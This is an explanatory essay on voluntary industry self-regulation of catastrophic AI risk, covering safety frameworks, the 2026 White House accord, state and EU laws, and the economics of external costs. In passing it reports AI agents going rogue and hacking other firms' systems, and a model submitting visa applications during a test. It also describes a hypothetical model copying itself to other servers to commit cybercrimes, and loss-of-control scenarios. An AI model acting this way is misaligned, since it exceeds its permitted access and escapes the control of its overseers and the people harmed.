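# The case for leaving catastrophic AI risk to voluntary company responsibility

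## What it means to leave catastrophic risk to the companies

Supporters of voluntary responsibility think the companies building the most capable AI systems should manage the risk of very large disasters themselves. Each company would test its own systems, choose its own precautions and publish promises about both, and governments would add no new rules backed by penalties. The position has influence in the United States, where the president and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September 2026. Critics reply that most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company that caused it, so the company has too little reason to prevent it.

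Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a system that qualified two years ago may not qualify now. A single system can write software, answer questions about chemistry and work as an agent, meaning it carries out a long task on a computer without a person directing each step. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta in the United States. Many other firms build products on these systems, but the argument over voluntary responsibility is mostly not about them.

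Catastrophic risk is the chance that an event or series of linked events will cause many deaths or at least billions of dollars in damage, up to human extinction. California lawmakers have defined it as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The term doesn't cover biased hiring software or chatbots that harm individual users, however serious the harm.

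A catastrophe could come about through misuse, accident or loss of control. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier development, describes a case of misuse in which someone steals an advanced system and uses it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An accident might involve an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. While doing its assigned job, it installs a faulty update, and a whole region loses power for weeks. In a loss of control, the system pursues a goal that nobody wanted it to have, and people cannot stop or correct it. Milder failures of control have already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters story.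 These differences matter when people argue about responsibility, because a company can blame the criminal after misuse but may have nobody else to blame after an accident or a loss of control.

Voluntary responsibility covers the safety measures that a company chooses or promises to take and may change or drop without a legal penalty. A measure's cost doesn't affect whether it is voluntary, so a precaution on which a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars can still be voluntary. A company may openly drop a voluntary promise, but if it lies to customers or investors about its safeguards, it may break consumer protection or securities law.

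### How a safety framework works

Frontier developers put voluntary responsibility into practice through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ and the companies revise them often, but each company promises to put certain safeguards in place before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

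Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a good example because it was not obvious whether the model crossed the capability threshold for weapons in the company's policy at the time. A model would cross that threshold if it could significantly help someone with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

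Anthropic then had to find out whether the model had this ability. Testing it directly would have meant making a weapon, so the company used indirect tests. It asked the model questions about laboratory work and had specialists probe its knowledge. It also ran trials in which some people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon with the model's help, while others had only the internet. Much better plans from the first group would be a warning that the model had the ability.

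Anthropic adopted the stronger protections as a precaution. The results did not prove that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule this out, although it had for earlier models. It ran classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes, to block material on weapons. It also protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the classifiers. It required two people to approve access to the weights and capped how fast data could leave the computers that held them.

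Anthropic itself wrote the threshold, designed the tests, judged the results and picked the safeguards, and it could have rewritten the policy too. It acted cautiously in this case, but no American law at the time would have stopped it from interpreting the same results less cautiously.

### Positions that resemble it

Supporters of voluntary responsibility treat the risk as real, since somebody who thought AI catastrophes impossible would have no use for capability thresholds or auditors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among those who signed the September accord, and he told reporters the same day that the technology has "very real risks". Supporters and critics disagree about who should manage the danger.

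Supporters of voluntary responsibility would keep existing law but reject new requirements that a company must meet before any harm occurs. Criminal statutes would still apply to a person who used AI to attack a power station, and the victims of a careless company could still sue. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that there is so little regulation in advance that tort law, under which injured people claim damages, will largely govern frontier development until that changes. The legal system would therefore act mostly after the harm.

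People use the word "self-regulation" for two different arrangements. One is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets rules for its members and can punish them, usually under government supervision. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine a member or expel it from the business. The other is a frontier developer keeping its own promises, with no such body to enforce them. An advocate of voluntary responsibility who cites the brokers' regulator as a model is therefore describing a different arrangement, since a broker cannot drop the rules at will.

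Many people also ask companies to act voluntarily without thinking that this is enough. In September 2026, five state legislators who had led the passage of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked frontier developers to agree among themselves to slow development, with outside parties verifying the agreement. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the legislators explained that the technology was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and added that such an agreement would not replace government action. Hardly anyone objects to voluntary precautions by companies, but people disagree about whether governments can rely on them alone.

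### From promises to licences

Policies for frontier AI can be roughly ranked by how many safety decisions they leave to the company. Voluntary responsibility leaves the company all of them. A disclosure law leaves it nearly as many, because the company must publish its safety framework and report serious incidents but still chooses its own precautions. Liability reform changes what a company pays after a disaster, for instance by making it pay for harm even when it was not careless, or by requiring it to carry insurance. The company still chooses its precautions, but bad choices can cost it more.

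Mandatory audits go further, because an outside party examines the company's conduct. If the auditor only checks whether the company kept its own promises, the company still decides what to promise. An audit against a public standard takes that decision away from the company. Licensing goes furthest, because a company may not release a system, or in stricter versions train one, until a public authority agrees. The company then has to show that the system is safe enough, whereas without a licence requirement officials who want to stop a release have to show that it is dangerous.

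The order is not perfect, since severe liability could easily cost a company more than a light audit. Still, there are many options between voluntary promises and licensing. Contributors to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, think it unwise to rely entirely on self-regulation, but they treat regulation in advance as only one of several legal strategies. A person can therefore reject voluntary responsibility and also oppose licensing. A good argument against licensing does not by itself justify relying on promises alone, though participants in the debate often treat it as if it did.

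### The Joint Commitment and the Dumfries House Principles

The clearest current form of voluntary responsibility is the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Donald Trump released on 29 September 2026 after a White House lunch with technology executives. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the people who signed alongside Trump: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

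The signatories state the principle in half a sentence: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces much of the text, including the four layers of control that each company is to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
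2. An internal team with the power to check that these controls work and to see that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the arrangement and receives the reports of the internal teams and the auditors.

The layers fit together reasonably well. One group runs the controls, two others check them, and the board hears from all three. However, none of the four points sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back, which is the purpose of a capability threshold. The company also decides what the controls are meant to do, and the auditor checks whether they do it.

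Trump called the accord "morally binding", which accurately describes its legal status. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball noted that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* states the critics' verdict in its title but treats the safeguards themselves as sensible.

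In December the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse observed in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Deadlines do make failure easier to see, which helps if embarrassment is the only penalty.

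A second set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, appeared in Britain on 4 December 2026. They came out of confidential talks led by the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts policy discussions, after King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The ten principles set out what AI development should respect, including human accountability, a fair sharing of benefits and "prudence at the frontier". They are much more general than the American accord. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states explicitly that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

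Observers disagree about which companies have made a promise, which makes it hard to hold a company to one. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, and adds that it is unclear how binding the principles are. The Ditchley Foundation names participants from those companies only as contributors.

### The rules that already bind

Company responsibility for catastrophic risk is no longer entirely voluntary in California. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The company still writes the framework and may revise it if it publishes its reasons, so it chooses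 what to promise but can no longer legally ignore a promise it has published.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, and Bores and colleagues consider the California, New York and Illinois laws the three strongest that American states have enacted.

The European Union has gone further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, regardless of their own policies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

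The United States has no federal statute of this kind. Congress is at an impasse, Trump continues to oppose legislation, and Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap in the absence of a law. The June 2026 executive order on model review was also voluntary and, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains, gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. Voluntary responsibility therefore describes federal policy fairly well, California's only in part, and the European Union's hardly at all. A company that sells in all of these places could return to promises alone only if legislators repealed existing laws.

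### Who holds the position

Frontier developers are mostly not the main defenders of voluntary responsibility, at least in what they publish. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five large developers and found that they differed widely on whether anyone should be able to delay a release. Its source for Microsoft was a 2023 paper that proposed licences. Microsoft has since restated its view in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026), which calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models.

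| Company | What should happen before a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | No review; during training, the company would give the government partly trained models and technical staff | External audits do not appear in its statement |
| Google | The developer certifies its own model to a new body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first mainly of whether a company followed its own process |
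| OpenAI | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation becomes the main testing body; no stated view on whether it could halt a release | Every state law should require independent audits |
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models and can block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment as one safeguard |
| Microsoft | Government testing is compulsory for the most advanced models | Qualified third parties assess models, with closer scrutiny as risk grows |

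Meta comes closest to pure voluntary responsibility. In the statement that Pielemeier and colleagues examined, Zuckerberg argues that being delayed "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. Yet Meta also signed an accord that commits it to an external auditor, which its own statement does not mention. Google proposes something closer to a self-regulatory organisation than to voluntary promises alone. OpenAI wants state law to require a safety framework, independent audits and incident reports. Anthropic and Microsoft take positions close to licensing, although Anthropic also signed the Joint Commitment. For most of the signatories, a signature therefore shows willingness to make voluntary promises but is little evidence of whether they think such promises suffice.

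The American administration is the position's most powerful supporter. On the day of the accord, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", rejected calls for guardrails and said "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology. But within two weeks the new AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

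Outside government, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, has given the accord a qualified welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" and sees in it a path towards a standard of self-regulation. The paper is friendlier to voluntary responsibility than anything from Anthropic or Microsoft, but it still treats other questions about governing frontier AI as open.

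### The argument in six premises

Supporters seldom set out their case in full, and different supporters lean on different parts of it. Assembled in its strongest form, it runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe would cost a frontier developer so much that the company has enough reason to guard against one.
2. Competition between developers does not undo this.
3. Existing law, above all the threat of lawsuits, covers the rest.
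4. Companies know more about their systems, and about how to make them safe, than regulators do.
5. New binding rules would do more harm than good.
6. Companies keep the promises they publish.

Conclusion: governments should leave the management of catastrophic risk to frontier developers and add no new binding rules.

A frontier developer would rather avoid a catastrophe, and it will take some precautions for that reason alone. For the case for voluntary responsibility to hold, self-interest and the courts must together lead developers to take as much care as the danger to everybody warrants, and to keep taking it while rivals race to release their own models.

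The claim that new rules would do more harm than good depends less on the other claims. A supporter could concede that companies take too little care and still oppose regulation because officials would make things worse. That view is coherent, but it rests on pessimism about government, not on trust in the companies. The case for voluntary responsibility does, however, depend on companies keeping their promises. If a company may abandon its safety framework once it becomes expensive, the company's expertise protects the public only while safety doesn't conflict with profit.

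## Harm to outsiders as an external cost

An external cost, or negative externality, is harm from an activity that falls on people who neither carry it out nor buy what it produces. In the textbook case, a factory's owner and customers agree on a price for the goods, and the neighbours pay for the extra washing its smoke causes. Critics of voluntary responsibility think an AI catastrophe would be an external cost on an enormous scale. If they are right, even a well-run, law-abiding frontier developer will spend too little on preventing one.

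*Anatomy of Market Failure I*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, traces the modern theory to *The Economics of Welfare*, which the English economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920. Pigou compared what an investor gains from putting a little more money into a business with what everybody together gains from it. Businesspeople generally look only at their own gain, which does no damage while the two amounts are equal. The amounts differ when someone who sells a service to one person incidentally helps or harms others, and nobody can charge those who benefit or make the seller compensate those who suffer. One of Pigou's examples is a landowner who preserves game and whose rabbits overrun the farm next door.

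Pigou saw that private contracts could not fully solve this problem. If a tenant farmer neglects the soil because the lease is about to end, landlord and tenant can write a better lease, but a neighbour troubled by rabbits has no lease to rewrite. Similarly, a frontier developer and a bank that uses its model can agree on who pays if the model fails, but their contract does nothing for people who would die in a pandemic that the model helped someone start. Pigou therefore looked to the state, which could tax harmful activities and pay bounties for helpful ones. Where the effects of many people's decisions interacted, as in the building of a town, he thought direct control might also be necessary.

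### Why a careful company still does too little

Care is whatever a company spends, in money or delay, to make harm less likely or less severe. Let x be the amount it spends, H the harm a catastrophe would do, and p(x) the probability of the catastrophe, which falls as x rises. Society wants the level of care that minimises

x + p(x)H

The company bears only a share of the harm, s, through lost business, lawsuits and a lower share price. It minimises

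x + p(x)sH

If s, the company's share of the total expected harm, is 1, its expected losses equal society's, and self-interest leads it to take the right amount of care. If s is smaller, it stops too early. A company keeps spending until the last dollar of care reduces its own expected losses by one dollar, and that same dollar reduces society's by 1/s dollars. With s at 5%, the company stops while one more dollar of care would still prevent about $20 of expected harm.

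An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening. A $10 billion safety measure would cut the chance to 0.5%. Society's expected gain is half a percent of $10 trillion, or $50 billion, which is five times the cost. The company is worth $500 billion, so it can lose no more than that. Its expected gain is half a percent of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, so it declines to spend the $10 billion.

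Suppose also that every further $10 billion halves the remaining chance.

| Spending on care | Chance of catastrophe | Society's expected gain from this step | Company's expected gain from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 billion | falls from 1% to 0.5% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Second $10 billion | falls from 0.5% to 0.25% | $25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Third $10 billion | falls from 0.25% to 0.125% | $12.5 billion | $0.63 billion |
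| Fourth $10 billion | falls from 0.125% to 0.0625% | $6.25 billion | $0.31 billion |

Society would want the company to take the first three steps and skip the fourth, but the company takes none of the four. The first step would pay for itself only if the company had at least $2 trillion at stake, and the third only if it had at least $8 trillion. Economists say that a company internalises a cost when it has to bear the cost itself and so considers it in its decisions. Internalising a small part of a very large harm may not change the company's behaviour at all.

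Nobody at this company has to be reckless or dishonest for it to reject the measure. Its managers have estimated the danger correctly, have broken no rule, and would buy the measure at once if it cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion. On this model, companies will take many precautions and pass over the expensive ones, so it is hard to draw conclusions from the precautions they do take. Anthropic's filters and security controls for Claude Opus 4 are what one would expect if companies took enough care, but a company with a fairly small s might well have adopted them too.

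The model does not specify the size of s, and much of the disagreement about voluntary responsibility is about how large it is. Losing customers after an accident raises s, and so does the threat of damages, at least up to the amount a company can pay. Managers may also care about strangers and spend more to protect them than the company's financial interest would justify. But defenders who say that a catastrophe would be terrible for the company show only that s is above zero.

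### Why the victims cannot pay for safety

The economist Ronald Coase made the best-known reply to Pigou in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He pointed out that such harm is reciprocal, because the factory harms its neighbours by smoking, but the neighbours harm the factory if they make it stop. He thought economists should ask which harm is more serious. *Essential Ronald Coase* (Essential Scholars, 2023) explains that Pigou implicitly assumed the neighbours had a right to clean air, whereas Coase thought it was often unclear who held the right.

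Coase argued that, if bargaining cost nothing, the outcome would be the same whether or not the law made people pay for the harm they caused. His example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. A third animal would destroy an extra $3 of crops each year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third animal costs the rancher $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 for the rancher to keep only two, and a rancher who adds the third animal gives up that money. The animal costs the rancher $3 either way, so the law affects who pays whom but not whether the rancher adds the animal.

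The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical safety measure, which would cost the company $10 billion and is worth $50 billion to the public. The public could pay the company $20 billion to adopt it, and both would be better off. If people could really make such bargains, external costs would give governments no reason to regulate.

Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe include nearly everyone alive, and nobody knows in advance which of them it would hurt. Spread over eight billion people, the $50 billion gain comes to about $6 each, less than it would cost to find each person and explain the offer. Each person also has a reason not to contribute, because they would be just as safe if everybody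 else paid. Giving the public the right to be free from the risk would not help, because the company would then need consent from billions of people, any one of whom could refuse. People also could not easily check whether the company had installed the measure they had paid for, and those not yet born could not take part.

Coase recognised that when bargaining is this costly, the law's starting point matters a great deal, because people cannot correct a bad one by bargaining. Under voluntary responsibility, the starting point is that a company may impose the risk unless it chooses otherwise. Coase's theory gives no reason to expect that arrangement to produce a good level of care.

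Coase's argument does help the defenders in other ways. He warned that whoever causes a harm may not be the person who can avoid it most cheaply. If a railway must pay for every field its sparks burn, farmers will keep planting beside the track. Something similar could hold for biological weapons, because companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders for dangerous sequences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) recommended such screening alongside safeguards on AI models. Ordinary people, though, have no comparable way to protect themselves. Coase also thought that officials make costly mistakes and that doing nothing about a harm is sometimes best. He conceded that this did not settle "where the boundary line should be drawn" between regulation and leaving things alone.

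### Extinction would kill the developers too

Matthew Barnett raised a stronger objection in June 2024, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum beneath Barnes's *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The post introduced a report by Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on giving. The report had compared AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers. Barnett granted that AI has external costs "like any technology" but saw nothing unusual in that. He argued that if AI caused human extinction, its developers would die along with everyone else, so it was unclear whether rational, fully informed developers would have any incentive to race dangerously.

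Unlike the owner of a chemical plant, who can live upstream of its pollution, AI developers could not escape an extinction they caused. That gives them some reason to take care, but not necessarily enough.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that skipping a precaution adds a one in 10,000 chance of human extinction and makes the founder of an AI company $1 billion richer. The founder values their own life at $100 billion. One ten-thousandth of that is $10 million, so a founder who considers only personal gain and loss will skip the precaution. In expectation, that decision kills 800,000 people. The founder would take the precaution only if skipping it added more than a one in 100 chance of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths.

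The danger that AI executives share with everyone else protects people well against large and obvious gambles, but much less against small risks, which can matter enormously when eight billion lives are at stake. It also does little to prevent catastrophes short of extinction. A pandemic that killed ten million people, or a long regional power failure, would probably leave most AI executives alive and their families safe.

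The company's decision to release a system depends on its share of the benefits as well as its share of the harm. Let B be the total benefit of the release and g the share of it that the company collects. Leaving aside spending on care, society wants the release if B is greater than pH, and the company wants it if gB is greater than psH. If g and s are equal, the company makes the right decision about whether to release, because its benefits and losses are reduced in the same proportion. If g is larger than s, the company will release some systems that society would prefer it didn't.

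A developer's owners and staff may collect a substantial part of what its system earns, but they account for only a tiny fraction of the lives at risk from extinction. The size of the harm changes the incentives, because a company can lose no more than it is worth and its people no more than their own lives. Any further harm falls entirely on others. Most technologies cause accidents small enough for the company responsible to bear much of the cost. This difference also answers the claim that AI is not unusual. Barnett allowed that AI's benefits and harms would both be large, but seemed to assume that size alone changed little.

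Barnett thought the greater danger was ignorance, because nobody can easily predict what will happen once AI has been in wide use for a long time. That is a good point, and the model of care does not capture it, since it treats p(x) as known. Even a company that would bear the entire harm will take too little care if it mistakes a 1% danger for a 0.01% danger. Barnett added that a tax or regulation suits an external cost, but ignorance calls for research into what AI is likely to do.

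The two problems overlap, because finding out what a model can do is itself a form of care. Much of the benefit goes to the public and to rival companies, so a developer has too little reason to pay for the research. Pigou considered scientific research the most important example of a service whose provider cannot collect full payment. But some of the ignorance would remain however much companies spent, and regulators would share it.

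### The benefits that innovators do not collect

External effects can also be good. Pigou noted that inventors often cannot keep their methods secret or patent them, so the reward soon passes to the public through lower prices. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American producers kept a "minuscule fraction" of the return from technological advances between 1948 and 2001. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, puts the figure at about 2.2% of the total surplus, which is the value to society above the cost of producing the innovation. The estimate assumes that innovators capture about 7% at first and that this share then declines.

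Defenders can use this figure against any measure that slows AI. If developers collect $2.20 of every $100 of value they create, they already have too little incentive to develop useful systems, and extra costs would weaken it further. This is a serious argument, because people who worry about external costs cannot consistently ignore external benefits.

The argument from Nordhaus's figure is stronger for moderate disasters than for the very worst ones, as the company in the earlier example shows. That company bears 5% of a $10 trillion harm. If it collected only 2.2% of the benefits, it would be too cautious about releasing its system, as the defenders fear. But its losses cannot exceed $500 billion, so its share of the harm shrinks as the harm grows. Once the harm exceeds about $23 trillion, the company bears less than 2.2% of it and becomes too willing to release the system.

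The figure is also an average across American business in the second half of the twentieth century. An AI developer could capture more than that if few rivals matched its models, or less if competition drove prices down. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the free-market blog Cafe Hayek, reports Nordhaus's suggestion that innovators may accept such a low return because they are too optimistic. If so, developers who overrate their chances of success may also underrate the chance of disaster, which would weaken the case for relying on them to judge risk.

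Whatever the right figure for AI is, it does not justify low spending on care. Society receives the benefits of a system whether or not the company guards the weights properly or pays for better tests. An engineer still has to use enough steel in a bridge, even if the bridge is worth far more to the town than the engineer's fee. Pigou's scheme allowed for both bounties and restraints. If innovators earn too little, governments can likewise support innovation directly, for instance with research grants, and still insist on care.

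Measures that delay development are harder to judge because the public loses something too. The $10 billion measure in the example produces a net gain of $40 billion. If it also held back a useful system for several months, it would be worth taking for society only if the public lost less than $40 billion from the delay. A defender can reasonably demand this calculation for every proposal that slows development, but the company is badly placed to do it alone because most of the harm and most of the benefit fall outside its accounts.

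### How the argument entered AI policy

In 2023, before any of today's frontier AI laws took effect, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that guardrails were necessary to stop innovation from "imposing excessive negative externalities on society". The 24 contributors included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, although they did not speak for their employers or necessarily agree with every claim.

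Anderljung and colleagues based their case for regulation mainly on technical problems. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, users can bypass its safeguards, and other people can copy or steal it. Copying makes the external cost worse, because the developer loses control of the model while the danger to outsiders continues. After Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it would probably be insufficient for frontier AI. They also warned that rushed regulation could hold back safety research.

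Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, gave external costs as a reason for governments not to rely on self-regulation. They added that these costs might exceed what developers could pay to the people they harmed. They listed misaligned incentives as a separate reason, although external costs are one of the main causes of misaligned incentives. They accepted part of the case for self-regulation, assuming that developers were best placed to invent new safety practices. They therefore recommended that the law begin with broad principles and that regulators closely supervise how companies apply them.

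Both works based the claim that companies would underinvest largely on economic theory. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports later evidence from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may change their answers. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, the experts rated on five-point scales how vulnerable different groups were and how responsible each group was for dealing with the risk.

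The experts judged AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. For responsibility, they gave the affected public only 2 to 3 on most risks. They gave general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies 4 to 5. They typically rated the developers' own vulnerability 3 to 4, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulatory action.

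Saeri and colleagues concluded that "relying on developers' voluntary action alone is insufficient". This was their own inference, as they did not ask the experts about it, and the ratings alone do not establish it. Airline passengers are also more vulnerable than aircraft makers, and they note that other dangerous industries address this difference with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. Their definition of responsibility also combined the duty to act, the ability to act and the actor's part in causing the harm. A high rating for developers could therefore partly reflect their skills, which would be consistent with the case for voluntary responsibility.

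The experts' estimates of catastrophe bear more directly on whether companies take enough care. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the panel estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments added no new precautions, and about a 12% chance if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". If the experts were right, in late 2025 companies and governments had yet to take many precautions whose benefits would exceed their costs.

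The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction. The panelists were AI risk specialists, some self-nominated, and such specialists often give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with good track records. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different measures. The precautions also included action by both governments and companies, so the estimates cannot show how much of the missing care the companies should have supplied.

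## Reputation, customers and self-preservation as reasons for care

Frontier developers take many precautions that no law requires, so they must have other reasons for taking them. Supporters of voluntary responsibility point to customers who want reliable products, reputation, staff who can leave, investors, fear of later regulation and the founders' own convictions. In the model of care, each of these can raise s, the share of the expected harm that counts in the company's decisions. They raise s much more for some kinds of harm than for others, and least where the victims have no dealings with the company.

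### What each motive can reach

Customers can punish a developer quickly. If an AI agent deletes a bank's records, the bank will cancel its contract and other banks will hear about it. Some safety work serves customers directly, since a model that does what people ask is more useful and less dangerous. But a customer has no reason to pay extra to stop another user from starting a pandemic, and may dislike the precautions, because a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses also hinders honest biologists.

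Concern for its reputation gives a company a reason to avoid harming strangers as well as customers, because people think badly of companies that harm either. But people have to find out about the harm and know which company was responsible. If thieves copy a model's weights and someone uses the copy in an attack a year later, investigators may never trace it to the developer whose security failed. People also need earlier incidents to judge a company by. An airline can lose passengers after a string of near misses, before any crash, but the first AI catastrophe might come without smaller accidents preceding it.

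Engineers know about dangers that customers and journalists cannot see, so they are well placed to insist on protection for outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it powerfully counters commercial pressure against such practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that people who want a job at Anthropic will praise whatever they think fits its culture, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

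Many employees evidently doubt that their own influence is enough to make their companies cautious. In July 2026, 1,386 people who work at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. They said that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

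Investors lose money when a company has a disaster, and they do not always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced a delay in training the company's next model, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will never tolerate a delay. However, shareholders can lose only what they invested, so their stake in a catastrophe is as limited as the company's. A pension fund that owns shares in every large business has a wider interest, because a catastrophe would hurt all its holdings at once, but it seldom knows enough to tell a developer which precautions to take.

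A company may also take care to persuade legislators that regulation is unnecessary. This motive favours precautions that legislators can see, such as a published framework or an announced delay, over less visible ones, such as better server security. It also depends on a believable threat of regulation, and President Trump has promised never to stifle the technology's growth. If fear of binding rules helps keep companies careful, a government that relies on voluntary care weakens it by ruling out such rules for good.

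Of these motives, only founders' convictions can work when nobody is watching. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But he also believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is a reason to keep going. A sincere founder who underestimates the danger will still take too little care. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei was calling for restraint, and concludes that people should take his warnings seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

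### Accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt strangers

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a company's customers (product accidents) from those that hurt third parties (non-product accidents). Trout also separates small, frequent accidents from large, rare ones, with "large" meaning more than $100 million in harm, well below the usual thresholds for catastrophic risk.

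| | Customers are the victims | Third parties are the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A power tool without certain safety features injures its user. **With AI:** a consumer takes faulty advice from a model and suffers minor harm. | A waste facility regularly leaks small amounts of toxins. **With AI:** a model reproduces somebody else's copyrighted material. |
| Large, rare and sudden | A manufacturing defect causes a fatal plane crash. **With AI:** a coding agent that one firm bought from another puts a bug into a core technology platform, and systems shut down widely. | A nuclear reactor melts down, or an oil rig has a major spill. **With AI:** a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. |

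The table leaves out deliberate misuse because nobody can insure themselves against their own crimes. Nearly all the victims of misuse would also be third parties. Most of the catastrophes in this debate therefore belong either in the bottom right-hand corner or outside the table, and in both cases the victims would mostly be third parties.

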